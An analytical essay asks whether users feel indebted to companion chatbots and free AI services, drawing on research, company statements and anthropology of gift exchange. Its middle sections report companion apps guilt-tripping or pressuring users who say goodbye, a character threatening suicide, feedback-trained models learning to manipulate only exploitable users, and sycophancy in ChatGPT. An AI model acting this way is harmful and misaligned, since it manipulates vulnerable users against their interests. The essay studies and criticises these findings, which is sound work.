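Interviews and forum posts over-represent people with something striking to report. *From Reliance to Overreliance* used a less selective source, conversations that Character.AI and Replika users had donated to researchers. After removing pure role-play, the team had 114 conversations from 110 adults. Annotators looked for 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance and found at least one in 63.2 per cent of the conversations. But these behaviours appeared in only 9.8 per cent of the users' messages, and about three-fifths of those messages came from five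 conversations. The annotators saw signs of harm connected with the chatbot in 12 conversations, or 10.5 per cent.

The coding behind the 63.2 per cent covered much more than dependence. The most common behaviour was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, which included asking a character to talk about its life as a spy. Sharing details of one's private life also counted. Relying on the chatbot for comfort or emotional support, which is closer to dependence, occurred in 16 of the 114 conversations. The coding had no separate category for guilt toward the chatbot.

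One of the 12 conversations with signs of harm comes closer than any other published case to showing a user who feels indebted to a chatbot for its help. A woman treated a character called Alaric as her romantic partner, and he had supported her through difficult experiences. She told him that he had saved her and helped to keep her alive, and that she felt really guilty for not making as much time for him as she should. (The researchers lightly paraphrased all quotations.)

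Other things she said complicate this reading. She complained that Alaric used to send her messages, flowers and poems but no longer did, and that he seemed less invested in the relationship. People who feel indebted to someone don't usually complain that he has stopped giving them things. She also said it hurt to see him stuck when there was so much he wanted to do, which shows concern for his welfare. She sounds like someone in a long-term couple, where neither partner tracks exactly what they owe the other but both notice neglect.

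### Debt and duty of care

A user can keep talking to a chatbot after she meant to stop because she feels indebted to it or because she feels a duty to care for it. Indebtedness should grow with the amount of help she has received and ease once she has made a fair return. If she feels a duty of care, she should instead find it harder to leave the more distressed the chatbot seems, and easier when it seems content, even if she has given it nothing.

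Most of the reported cases fit a duty of care better.

| Case | What the user had received | What the chatbot seemed to need | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student comforts a companion that fears losing him | Someone to complain to | Reassurance | Duty of care |
| A woman repeatedly swears her love to an insecure companion | Affection | Reassurance | Duty of care |
| Replika users check on it to keep it happy | Varied | Attention | Duty of care |
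| A teenager feels guilty about pursuing someone at school | Not reported | Not to be hurt | Duty of care, or loyalty |
| A woman's companion threatens suicide when she tries to leave | Company and imaginary presents | To be kept from harm | Duty of care, mixed with fear |
| A woman hesitates to delete Replika after her exam | Support while she needed it | Not reported | Either |
| A woman thanks Alaric for saving her life and regrets neglecting him | Support she credited with her survival | Time and attention | Debt, mixed with care |

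The teenager's guilt may come from a belief in exclusivity rather than a duty of care. People who are dating usually think it wrong to pursue someone else, even if their partner has done them no favours and would not be badly hurt. A user who regards a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend could apply the same rule to it.

This sorting relies on short accounts that researchers collected for other purposes. Few of the interviewers asked people whether they felt they owed the chatbot anything, and people who felt indebted might describe that feeling as caring. Still, users volunteered a good deal about the chatbot's feelings but very little about what it had done for them. If indebtedness were the main reason for their guilt, more of them would presumably have mentioned the chatbot's help.

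### What happens when users say goodbye

A sense of obligation should matter most when a user leaves a conversation. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied this moment experimentally in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In three sets of conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from 11.5 to 23.2 per cent, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

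They then audited six companion apps. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times on each app and counted the companion's reply as manipulative if it did one of six things, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, implying that leaving would hurt the companion, or hinting at something the user would miss.

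| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Across the other five apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of goodbyes drew manipulative replies. Most of these replies did not ask for care. The largest group complained that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth implied emotional harm to the companion, which is roughly 8 in every 100 goodbyes. A user of these apps would therefore meet needy farewells fairly often, but much less often than the overall figure might suggest.

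To test whether such replies keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Everyone then had to send a goodbye and received one of six replies, after which they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average further messages | Average extra time |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
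| A plea that she exists solely for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| A complaint that she never got an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| A promise of one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did. The plea for care was the least effective, and the most effective was the promise of one more thing, which works even on users who feel no obligation. The comparison exaggerates the effect of emotional pressure, though, because the friendly goodbye closed the conversation while the other replies invited an answer. An ordinary question, such as whether the user wanted a reminder for tomorrow, might also have kept people for a message or two, but the researchers did not test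 one.

Participants then rated how angry, curious, guilty and entertained they had felt when they read the reply. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another factor, in this case an emotion. Curiosity accounted for part of the extra engagement after the promise of one more thing. Anger accounted for part of the extra messages and words after every manipulative reply, but it did not keep people in the chat for longer, so they apparently replied sharply and then left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment accounted for any of the effects.

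The guilt questions measured whether people felt remorse about trying to end the conversation or wanted to apologise for it. A sense of debt or a duty of care could have produced either feeling, so this result is evidence against both in a first meeting with a stranger. It is weaker evidence about someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year. De Freitas and colleagues expected little guilt after 15 minutes, since people mostly feel it in close relationships. The mediation analysis also depends on accurate recall, because participants rated their feelings only after they had finished chatting.

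Participants' messages suggest politeness as another motive, which the ratings did not cover. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. In 75.4 per cent of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 42.8 per cent the participant was polite. Politeness was especially common after the plea for care, at 54.2 per cent. One person assured Jessie that she had been "more than enough" and told her to take care of herself, but another cheerfully told her that she was about to stop existing. The polite participants may have felt a little responsible for Jessie, or they may have said goodbye properly out of habit.

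A second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives more direct evidence about indebtedness. Participants talked to the companion for either 5 or 15 minutes before leaving. If people stay because they feel they owe the companion for its attention, those who talked for 15 minutes should have been slower to leave, but the length of the conversation made no difference. However, the researchers tested only the friendly goodbye and the promise of one more thing, so a plea for care might still work better after a longer conversation. The effect of months of use is also unknown.

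In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it. The average was 46 for a neutral reply, 43 for the promise of one more thing, 70 for the plea for care and 74 for the refusal to let go. The plea for care gained the fewest extra messages and was also one of the two replies most likely to drive people away. A company that knew this would have little reason to write needy goodbyes on purpose, at least for new users.

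### How training can produce neediness nobody asked for

A company can end up with needy goodbyes without anyone deciding to write them. In an invented example, an app answers a user who says goodnight with either "Sleep well, talk soon" or "Already? It gets so quiet here without you." The company sends each message to 1,000 people and records what they do next.

| | Neutral goodbye | Needy goodbye |
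|---|---|---|
| Wrote back within a minute | 50 | 120 |
| Stopped using the app within a month | 100 | 130 |

If the company judges messages by how many people write back, it will keep the needy message, regardless of what the 120 people felt. A program can make this choice without any employee reading either message.

Companies can also apply this kind of selection to every reply, which can make a chatbot needier even if the company selects only for longer conversations. One language model drafts several answers, and a second model, trained on past conversations to predict which answers keep people talking, picks one to send. Suppose one draft goodbye in ten is needy, because people in novels and films often protest when a lover leaves. If the first model writes four drafts each time and the second always picks a needy one when there is one, the share of needy goodbyes rises from 10 per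 cent to 34 per cent, the chance that at least one of the four drafts is needy (1 − 0.9⁴). If the company then retrains the first model to imitate the replies that were sent, about 34 per cent of its drafts will be needy, and choosing among four will raise the share of needy goodbyes to 81 per cent.

Which goodbye works better depends on what the company measures. In the example, the needy goodbye brings in 70 more immediate replies but loses 30 more users. If each of those 30 would have sent 100 messages over the following month, the company loses 3,000 messages to gain 70 replies, so the neutral goodbye is better for monthly use. But replies within a minute are much quicker to measure, so a company in a hurry may rely on them.

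Chai Research, whose app had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five commercial ones, described a real system of this kind in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). Its researchers trained a model to score possible replies, using signs of engagement such as whether the user continued the conversation. The app then generated several replies and sent the highest-scoring one. In tests with groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened the average conversation by up to 70 per cent. The researchers estimated that it would increase retention, the share of users who come back, by more than 30 per cent.

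Chai therefore increased engagement by selecting replies for it, but its researchers did not analyse whether the selected replies were funnier, more flattering or more needy. The audit took place about two years later, and Chai may have changed its methods by then. Even so, Chai's low rate is a reason not to treat either engagement training or needy goodbyes as evidence of the other.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues examined what a model learns from such signals. They trained language models to win approval from simulated users who wanted help with personal problems, bookings or political questions. Some of these users rated harmful answers highly, and the models learned to give such answers. In one exchange, a model encouraged a recovering drug addict to take a small dose to get through a week at work.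 When only 2 per cent of the simulated users would reward harmful answers, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved well with everyone else.

This matters for companion apps because pleading with users not to leave might put off most people but still work on a few. A model that can identify lonely users from their conversations could learn to plead only with them. A company that checked the average user's experience, or tested the app with contented employees, might never see this behaviour. The researchers used simulated users, so they showed what a training method can produce, not what any commercial chatbot has learned.

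OpenAI has documented a related failure in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and within days began to withdraw it because the model had become excessively agreeable. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its evaluations and a small trial with users had looked good. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people who tried the new version in OpenAI's tests were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

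If OpenAI's account is right, no one there intended to make ChatGPT flatter users. The case shows that a large provider can accidentally change a chatbot's social behaviour while training it on what users like. ChatGPT became more agreeable and full of praise, which may bring people back for reasons unrelated to guilt. The case is not evidence that ChatGPT learned to plead with users, and ratings are a different training signal from time spent chatting.

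### What providers say they aim for

Chai is the clearest case of a companion app selected for longer conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged training ChatGPT partly on users' ratings. De Freitas and colleagues did not establish where the manipulative goodbyes in PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika and Character.AI came from. They list training, developers' instructions and unplanned side effects as possible causes, and leave open whether the designers knew about them.

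Some providers say they do not aim for engagement, or not only for that. In *What We're Optimizing ChatGPT For* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do, but that it also paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. Return visits are also a measure of engagement, so a model trained to increase them could still learn to make users feel that it misses them. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about the user is, and that people should come back for the value they get and not out of compulsion.

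Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, argued in a 2024 TED talk that AI companions should promote human flourishing and warned against designing them to maximise engagement. Yet in the audit, Replika responded manipulatively to 31 per cent of goodbyes. Kuyda may have been describing an ideal the product had not reached, or the app's training may have had effects that nobody checked. Outsiders cannot tell from a statement of aims what a model has learned, and they seldom have access to the training signals that could settle the question.

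### Characters, role-play and instructions

Some of the needy behaviour comes from characters that users write for others to talk to on Character.AI and similar apps. The companion that threatened suicide was one of these. Another user had based it on a character from a book who had a mental illness. The woman who dated it did not know the book, and at first it had seemed like a gentleman. A model that plays a possessive, unstable man convincingly is following its instructions, whatever it was trained to maximise. The provider still decides whether any character may threaten suicide, but failing to prevent such threats is different from training a model to make them.

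For the audit, the researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so the rates for those apps partly reflect what people like to write and talk to. A character written as a jealous vampire, for example, will probably object when a user leaves. If drama makes such characters popular and the app displays popular characters most prominently, users will meet more of them even if the provider never trains its model on engagement.

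Role-play also makes users' replies hard to judge. Someone who begs a character for forgiveness may be sincerely distressed, or may be writing a good scene. The team that studied the donated conversations removed 41 that were entirely role-play for this reason, but the woman who thanked Alaric for saving her life also drank imaginary tea with him and included him in an imagined family. Her guilt may well have been real, since people often talk about true feelings inside a story, but an outside reader cannot be certain which of her statements she meant.

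Developers can also write persistence into a chatbot's instructions. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk for a month to a companion chatbot called Day, without telling them at first that it had been given particular aims for its conversations. When Day kept returning to a subject and asking how something had made them feel, some participants felt "pushed". Nobody had trained Day to increase engagement, but a few lines of instructions made these participants feel that it wanted something from them.

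An auditor could separate these causes by running the same character on a model before and after engagement training and saying goodbye to each version several hundred times. If pleading were more common after training, neither the character's author nor the conventions of romantic fiction could explain the difference. Repeating the test with users who had described themselves as lonely would show whether training had made the pleading selective. Usually only the provider has both versions of the model, so it would have to run the test or give an auditor access.

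## What do users give back for a free chatbot, and who receives it?

The provider pays for the computing power used to answer a question, even when the user pays nothing. Free users give the provider their words just by typing them, whether or not they mean to give something in return. Taking out a subscription is a deliberate choice. If people repay chatbots out of a sense of debt, the evidence should be in what they choose to give, such as a subscription.

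### Why "bargain" and not "gift"

The best-known attempt to explain free digital services through Mauss's theory came before modern chatbots. In *A Maussian bargain*, the sociologists Fourcade and Kluttz (2020) use the term "accumulation by gift" for how companies such as Google and Facebook acquired much of their data by giving things away. They note that most people signed up happily for a free service or accepted a friend's invitation, though critics often say that internet companies took personal data by something like robbery.

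They called the arrangement a bargain for two reasons. First, the company trades its service for something, even if that thing did not exist beforehand. A record of someone's searches, for example, exists only once she starts searching. Second, the user often sees no trade at all, or thinks she has got a bargain in the other sense, something valuable for next to nothing.

Bourdieu's idea of a shared pretence, which Fourcade and Kluttz borrow, fits free services only loosely. Two neighbours who trade dinners roughly agree on what a dinner is worth, but a company knows far more than its users about what it collects and how much it can earn from it. Fourcade and Kluttz themselves say that users do not appreciate the value of what they hand over.

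In kula exchange, a man who has received an armshell must decide, perhaps a year later, to give a necklace in return. Someone who uses a free website makes no second decision, because the software records what she does as she does it. She therefore cannot fail to repay, and her return comes without the delay that Bourdieu thought let people see a gift as generous.

Not charging users helps the company in several ways. Competition authorities find it harder to build a case against a product that has no price, and the company does not have to work out or disclose what the data are worth. Nobody can say when a free user has given enough, whereas a purchase ends when the buyer pays. Fourcade and Kluttz quote Julia Velkova, a researcher who studied an animation studio, the Blender Institute. The studio let her in on the understanding that she would share her work, but she could not tell how much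 she had to put on her blog. "It is impossible to say when a debt is repaid," she wrote. Her sense of obligation, however, was toward people she knew, who could see whether she was contributing.

Social media companies benefit from obligations of this kind between their users. Facebook invites people to share news with their friends. A man might post pictures of his new baby because his aunt would be hurt if he didn't, and she might comment because he would notice if she didn't. They feel obliged to each other, and Facebook gains content from both. In a 2012 email to senior colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that helping people share through outside apps was "not good for us unless people also share back to Facebook".

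### What designers said

Fourcade and Kluttz interviewed 23 people, mainly company founders, engineers, data scientists and privacy experts who had worked in the San Francisco Bay Area. They also spent more than 55 hours at industry and academic events, and traced how Facebook and MySpace changed their terms for outside developers.

One interviewee, a founder given the pseudonym Max Buck, ran a directory where people could look up contact details if they contributed their own. He called this a "give-to-get model". He said his terms of service were broad enough to let the company collect anything in users' email signatures. It was already storing this information but had not yet found a use for it. This is an example of an unpriced return, since even the company did not know what the information was worth.

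The people who supply the return are not always the ones who received the gift, as the history of Facebook's terms shows. From 2007, Facebook let outside apps see a user's connections. About 270,000 people installed one personality quiz, and its developer obtained data on as many as 87 million people, most of them friends of those who had taken it. Those friends had accepted nothing from the developer, so they can't have been repaying him. The data was later used for political marketing.

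These sources are good evidence of how companies arranged to get something back, but not of how users felt. Fourcade and Kluttz studied people who design and criticise such systems, and use "obligation" for several different things. A person may have to share because the service won't work otherwise, because her friends expect it, or because she has given up trying to avoid it. Only the second reason resembles the obligations Mauss described, and in that case she owes something to her friends.

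### A persona instead of friends

A free chatbot fits much of this account. The provider gets something in return for its service, users produce part of that return by using the service, and they may not notice the exchange. But most people talk to a chatbot alone, although there are exceptions such as Character.AI, where users write characters for one another. With no friends in the conversation, a user tells her news to the persona. If it asks how her job interview went and she answers, the provider receives what she wrote.

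A chatbot persona is a weaker source of obligation than a circle of friends in one important way. Fourcade and Kluttz argue that people find it hard to refuse free social media because they would miss out on what everyone else is doing. Someone who stops using a chatbot still gets invited to her friends' parties. A companion chatbot's pleas to stay may put some pressure on her, but she won't have to see it in her daily life after she quits, as she might a friend or colleague.

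People disclose much of what they tell chatbots in order to get help. A man who wants help with a letter from the tax office has to show the chatbot the letter, just as a patient has to tell a doctor where it hurts. The provider may gain from what he discloses, but he isn't disclosing it to repay help he has already had.

People sometimes return one confidence with another, even to a computer. In an experiment published in 2000, Youngme Moon had computers interview people about themselves. Some computers displayed a fact about their own situation, such as that they were rarely used to their full potential, before asking what had disappointed the person in life. People gave these computers more intimate answers. They were matching a disclosure rather than repaying a favour, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people feel indebted for help. But it suggests that a provider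 could obtain more personal data by having a persona talk about its own troubles.

Designers have long known about such effects. B.J. Fogg, who ran the 1997 colour-matching experiment, published a book on persuasive technology in 2003 that Fourcade and Kluttz describe as widely known in the industry. In it, he advised designers to create interactions that would last "like a long-standing, comfortable friendship". An engineer whom Fourcade and Kluttz interviewed said that people at technology companies had read all the books by behavioural psychologists and economists. This makes it less likely that companies create social pressure purely by accident, but it does not show that any chatbot provider intended to make users feel indebted.

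### What one free user hands over

Nadia, an imaginary adult in the United States, uses ChatGPT's free plan to prepare a dinner for eight friends. She pastes in their allergies, asks for a menu and gets a good one.

Below the menu, Nadia may see an ad for grocery delivery. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the first trials in the United States on 9 February. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, the ads have since reached 83 countries and the company has more than 100,000 advertisers. OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says they may appear on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan, but not on accounts the company identifies as belonging to people under 18, or in conversations about health, mental health or politics. The system matches ads to the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, can also use past chats and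 what ChatGPT remembers about the user. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked on an ad, but do not see Nadia's messages. OpenAI is therefore selling advertisers her attention and using what she writes to choose which ads she sees.

Her conversation may also help to train future models. OpenAI's 2025 policy let it train on conversations from free and individual paid accounts unless the user switched this off, but it did not train on business customers' conversations by default. In August 2025, Anthropic asked consumer users of its model Claude, including subscribers, to choose whether it could train on their chats, with permission switched on by default. If subscribers' conversations are used for training on the same terms as free users', training data can't be what users give in exchange for free access, because subscribers who don't change the setting provide it on top of their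 fee.

Nadia can also click a thumbs-up or choose between two versions of an answer. This takes her a second or two and gives the provider a judgement it would otherwise have to pay someone to make. Fourcade and Kluttz describe similar unpaid work on older services, where people improved Google's software by correcting a translation or by identifying objects in a picture to prove they were human.

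If she reaches the limit on free messages, she may subscribe. *Число платных подписчиков ChatGPT превысило 100 миллионов* (ПРАЙМ, 2026), a Russian news agency report citing Bloomberg, puts the number of paying ChatGPT subscribers at more than 100 million. That is about one in twelve of its 1.2 billion weekly users, up from one in eighteen earlier in the year. If the subscriber total includes accounts employers buy for their staff, fewer people are paying for themselves.

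A user of a companion app might spend money on her companion. Replika has reserved romantic relationships for subscribers and has sold virtual currency that buys clothes for the companion. Clothes look more like a present than anything else a user can give, because she can see her companion wearing them.

| What the user gives | Does she decide each time? | Who benefits? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations for training | No, one setting covers them all | The provider, and future users if the model improves |
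| Attention to ads | No, the ads come with the plan | The provider and the advertiser |
| A thumbs-up | Yes | The provider |
| A subscription | Once, and then it renews | The provider, and free users if it helps pay for them |
| A jacket for a companion | Yes | The provider |

The persona receives none of these returns, except within the fiction the user creates with the app. Only the thumbs-up, the subscription and the jacket require a decision that a feeling of debt could influence. Even buying the jacket may have nothing to do with debt, since people also buy outfits for video game characters that have never done anything for them.

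The average free user brings in little advertising money. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief financial officer gave the 3 billion dollar figure in early December. It is a full-year projection from recent sales, which included the Cyber Monday shopping rush. Before the holidays, the rate was 2 billion dollars. Spread over the roughly 1.1 billion people who use ChatGPT each week without paying, even the higher figure comes to less than 3 dollars per person per year. The Go plan costs about 5 dollars a month in countries such as India, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*, so one subscriber there brings in as much in a year as ads shown to about 22 average free users.

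The average hides large differences between countries. At Pinterest, which also earns money from advertising, the average user brought in $7.64 in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere, according to The Decoder. Nadia is probably worth far more to OpenAI than a student in Brazil who asks the same questions. If help creates a debt, both owe the same, but the company's income depends on which of them advertisers want to reach.

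### The case for an ordinary free sample

Explaining why a chatbot is free may not require a theory of the gift. Companies have long given things away to sell something else, and Elder-Vass (2014), who defended the idea of free gifts, explained how this works online in *Commerce, Community and Digital Gifts*. He used the term *inducement gift* for something a company gives to bring about transactions worth more to it than the gift. He described three kinds, which differ in how the company gets its return.

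A *marketing gift* leads to a later sale. Early in the twentieth century, Jell-O's salesmen could not legally sell the gelatine dessert door to door, so they gave away recipe books, and people who wanted to try the recipes had to buy Jell-O. A *solicitation gift* comes with a request for a voluntary return, as when a beggar hands a passer-by a flower and then asks for money. With a *loaded gift*, the recipient makes a hidden return by using it. Someone who searches with Google gives the company her attention and a description of what she wants, which it uses to sell advertising.

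By this classification, a free chatbot is mostly a marketing gift and a loaded gift. The free version shows people what the product can do, and its limits on messages and features give them a reason to pay for the better version. Users also give data and attention as they use it. Neither kind of gift depends on guilt. A housewife with a free recipe book bought Jell-O because she wanted to make the dessert, and Google can sell an ad alongside a search whether or not the searcher is grateful.

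Elder-Vass also expected people to feel little debt for digital gifts, since sharing another copy of a file involves almost no sacrifice. A company that can copy its product this easily can give it to enormous numbers of people and rely on revenue from the few who pay, so it does not need to press the rest. This applies less well to chatbots than to downloads, because each chatbot answer uses computing power. OpenAI tells users that the Free and Go plans require "significant infrastructure and ongoing investment" and that ads help to pay for them. A user who takes this seriously might feel that she ought to put up with the ads, but she might equally conclude that the advertisers have already paid for her.

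Many users presumably know that they are giving something in return. When Fourcade and Kluttz asked a founder they call Jake Ford about collecting personal data, he replied that people were getting the service free and companies "have to make money somehow". Commercial television has worked in a similar way for decades, and few people would suggest that viewers keep watching out of gratitude. On this view, free users are like shoppers who taste a free sample of cheese and walk on, while the shoppers who buy the cheese cover the cost.

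OpenAI has made part of the exchange unusually explicit. Free users can turn off ads if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. The settings explain this trade-off before users confirm it, and if they then run out of messages, OpenAI may show them a banner that lets them turn ads back on. OpenAI thus comes close to stating the terms on which users trade attention for extra messages, which fits poorly with the argument that companies gain by keeping the exchange vague. The argument still applies to training data, since no provider tells users what a year of conversations is worth.

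The economic sociologist Jens Beckert doubted that such services are gifts in any useful sense. In a review of Elder-Vass's later book on the digital economy, Beckert (2017) pointed out that users of Google and Facebook give something back involuntarily, immediately and usually without knowing it. A free chatbot can still count as a gift on the broad definition, but Beckert's objection is a serious problem for the idea that users are repaying a debt. People who do not know they are giving something back can't be doing it to relieve their conscience. They might even feel indebted for a service after already giving back many times its worth.

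### Does anyone pay because they feel they owe something?

People can feel obliged to a company even when they understand its motives. Malmendier and Schmidt (2012), in *You Owe Me*, ran experiments in which small gifts strongly influenced people in favour of the giver. The participants knew that the gift was meant to influence them, and reciprocated anyway. Chao (2015) found in a laboratory experiment that people reciprocated when a business meant to give them something, whatever its ulterior motive and however little they gained. So users may feel indebted to a chatbot even if they know why it is free.

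These experiments are more like a salesman's visit to a doctor than a chatbot subscription. Malmendier and Schmidt found the strongest effects when a third party bore the cost of the favour, as a patient might if the doctor prescribed the salesman's more expensive drug. A chatbot user who wants to be generous to the provider has to spend her own money.

People sometimes pay more than they have to. In 2007 the band Radiohead let people choose what to pay to download an album. Elder-Vass cites an average of about 6 dollars, although some paid nothing. He suggests that some people who buy the full version of a phone app that hardly differs from the free one also feel that its makers deserve something. Tobias Regner surveyed regular customers of an online record label that let them choose their price within a range, and reported in 2015 that reciprocity was the main motive for paying more. But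 it is harder to feel that way about a large technology company than about a musician. Fans know who made the music, and the label passed half of each payment to the artist.

In a field experiment at an American theme park, Ayelet Gneezy and colleagues offered more than 100,000 visitors a photograph taken during a ride. When visitors could pay whatever they liked, about 8 per cent bought the photograph, paying 92 cents on average. When half the money went to charity, fewer people bought one, but the average payment rose to over 5 dollars. Visitors apparently felt they should pay properly when a good cause would benefit, and felt much less pressure to be generous to the park.

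Free trials are closer to what chatbot companies offer. In a 2015 study of a digital television service, Hannes Datta and colleagues found that customers who had joined through a free trial left sooner than those who had paid from the start, and were worth less than half as much to the company on average. If the trial had made them feel indebted, they might have been expected to stay longer. The trial probably attracted people who were less interested in the first place, so it may still have created a little goodwill, but not enough to keep them.

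ChatGPT's subscription figures cannot show whether people pay out of a sense of obligation, because subscribers get a better product than free users do. Elder-Vass made the same point about phone apps: if the paid version is clearly superior, the simplest explanation for buying it is that people want it. Bayor and colleagues' interviews with Replika users address motive more directly, and none of the users who described the app's downsides mentioned feeling indebted to it.

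Default settings are a more likely explanation for why users give up their data than a feeling of debt. Fourcade and Kluttz cite a study of Facebook profiles in which the share that publicly displayed details such as home town or school doubled between 2009 and 2010. Until then, people had been showing less and less to strangers, but Facebook had made those details public unless users changed the setting. A user who has never opened ChatGPT's data controls may be handing over her conversations for the same reason.

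To detect repayment, a provider would have to ask for something that gives the user nothing in return, such as an optional payment that brings no extra messages or features. If users randomly assigned a more helpful chatbot paid more and also said they felt indebted, that would be evidence that they were repaying its help. The provider could make the request through the chatbot's persona for some users and through a plain company notice for others. Users who feel indebted to the persona should give more when it makes the request, even though the money goes to the same place.

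## How does a company that gives help differ from a kin group that gives it?

A company profits from giving help away, but relatives who help each other also expect to gain by it. A woman who feeds her brother's children through a bad year can hope that he will feed hers when her crops fail. Self-interest alone therefore doesn't distinguish a company's help from a family's.

### Giving without keeping accounts

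Maasai herders in East Africa pass animals to one another under several sets of rules. *Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, de Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) compares two of them. One is *esile*, which means debt. A man who receives a cow as esile must return an animal at least as valuable, and his heirs inherit the obligation if he dies first. A creditor who gives up on being repaid may from then on call him "Pasile", which means "one whose debt I have forgiven".

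*Osotua* means umbilical cord. Partners ask for animals only when in need, and only for as many as they need. A partner who is asked must give, unless this would endanger his own family's survival. The gift creates no debt, and it is improper even to talk about repayment. Despite the name, partners need not be relatives. They choose each other carefully, because people say that nobody can break an osotua tie.

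The researchers simulated pairs of families on a computer to find out which arrangement protects people better. Each family started with 70 animals and needed at least 64 to live on, and drought or disease sometimes killed part of a herd. Suppose one family is down to 50 animals and its partner has 90. Under osotua rules, the first family asks for the 14 it needs, and the second can spare them all. If the partner had only 70, it would give six. Under the debt rules, the first family gets nothing if it still owes animals from the last drought.

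In the simulation, herds lasted longest under osotua rules, next longest under debt rules, and shortest with no exchange. But osotua rules beat debt rules only if partners who could help did so at least 80 per cent of the time. Although the simulation leaves out quarrels and favourites, it shows why people who can't predict when they will need help might be wise to stop keeping track of who owes what.

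A man who has received animals five times and given none is still a good osotua partner. He cheats only if he asks when he isn't in need or refuses when he could give. Cattle are hard to hide, so partners can check whether he is in need or able to give. Herders sometimes keep animals in a friend's herd, but among 183 Mukogodo Maasai in Kenya, the size of a person's herd almost perfectly matched the number of animals that person owned.

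A free chatbot is a little like an osotua partner, since a user can ask for help repeatedly without running up a debt. But a provider that limits free messages usually sets the limit by the user's plan rather than by need, so someone in distress may reach it as quickly as someone choosing a film. The provider will also never need the user's help in return, as an osotua partner might in a drought.

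### What relatives cost

Giving according to need is hard on anyone who usually has something to spare. *Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?* (Jakiela and Ozier, 2015) measured how much people in 26 farming communities in western Kenya would sacrifice to hide money from relatives and neighbours. Each participant received either 80 or 180 shillings, about 1 or 2.35 US dollars, and nobody else knew which. They could save the money or invest some of it, with an even chance of getting back five times the amount invested or nothing.

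Some participants kept their results private, while others had to announce how much they had invested and whether it had paid off, but not how much they had saved. A woman with 180 shillings could therefore hide the extra 100 by investing no more than 80, since the others would assume that she might have received only 80. Each shilling invested returned two and a half on average, so if she would otherwise have invested 100, investing only 80 lost her 30 shillings in expected earnings.

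Women with the larger sum were about 10 percentage points more likely to invest 80 shillings or less if they had to make an announcement. The difference was 42 points for women with close relatives in the room, while for other women it was smaller and could have been due to chance. Having a husband present made no clear difference, so the women do not seem to have been hiding the money mainly from their husbands. Men showed no similar tendency. Other participants could pay to avoid the announcement, and 30 per cent of those who could afford to did so. They paid an average of 15 per cent of their earnings.

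Jakiela and Ozier estimated that women behaved as if they would have to hand over 4 per cent of any income that others could see, and about twice that if relatives were watching. These rates are low, but the researchers' simulations suggest that such pressure could greatly reduce the number of people who start businesses. The money in the study was a windfall, which people may feel more obliged to share than wages, although the researchers cite evidence that this distinction matters less in rural Kenya than in richer countries.

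Jakiela and Ozier also describe research in Cameroon, where members of credit cooperatives took out loans they did not need so that their relatives would think they had no money. Other researchers have found similar family obligations in poor American cities. But some people want to reveal what they have. In an experiment with low-income couples in urban Kenya, reported in *Show You the Money?*, 36 per cent of wives and 26 per cent of husbands gave up money to hide their earnings from their partner, while 20 per cent of wives and 31 per cent of husbands gave up money to reveal them.

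Families are therefore not a benign standard for judging companies. The women who hid money from their relatives may also have relied on them in a bad year, and the pressure to share is part of what makes such help available. A chatbot gives advice without pressing users to share their income.

### The two compared

Families and companies both vary, so the entries below describe typical cases.

| | Relatives or osotua partners | Provider of a commercial chatbot |
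|---|---|---|
| Does the giver ever need the receiver's help? | Yes, and perhaps soon | It needs many users, but hardly ever a particular one |
| Can a return reach the giver? | Yes | It reaches the provider, but not the persona |
| Who enforces fair dealing? | Relatives and neighbours | Courts, regulators, competitors and groups of users |
| Does the tie cover one need or many? | Many, including food, money and child care | Advice and company on almost any subject, but no meals or lifts |
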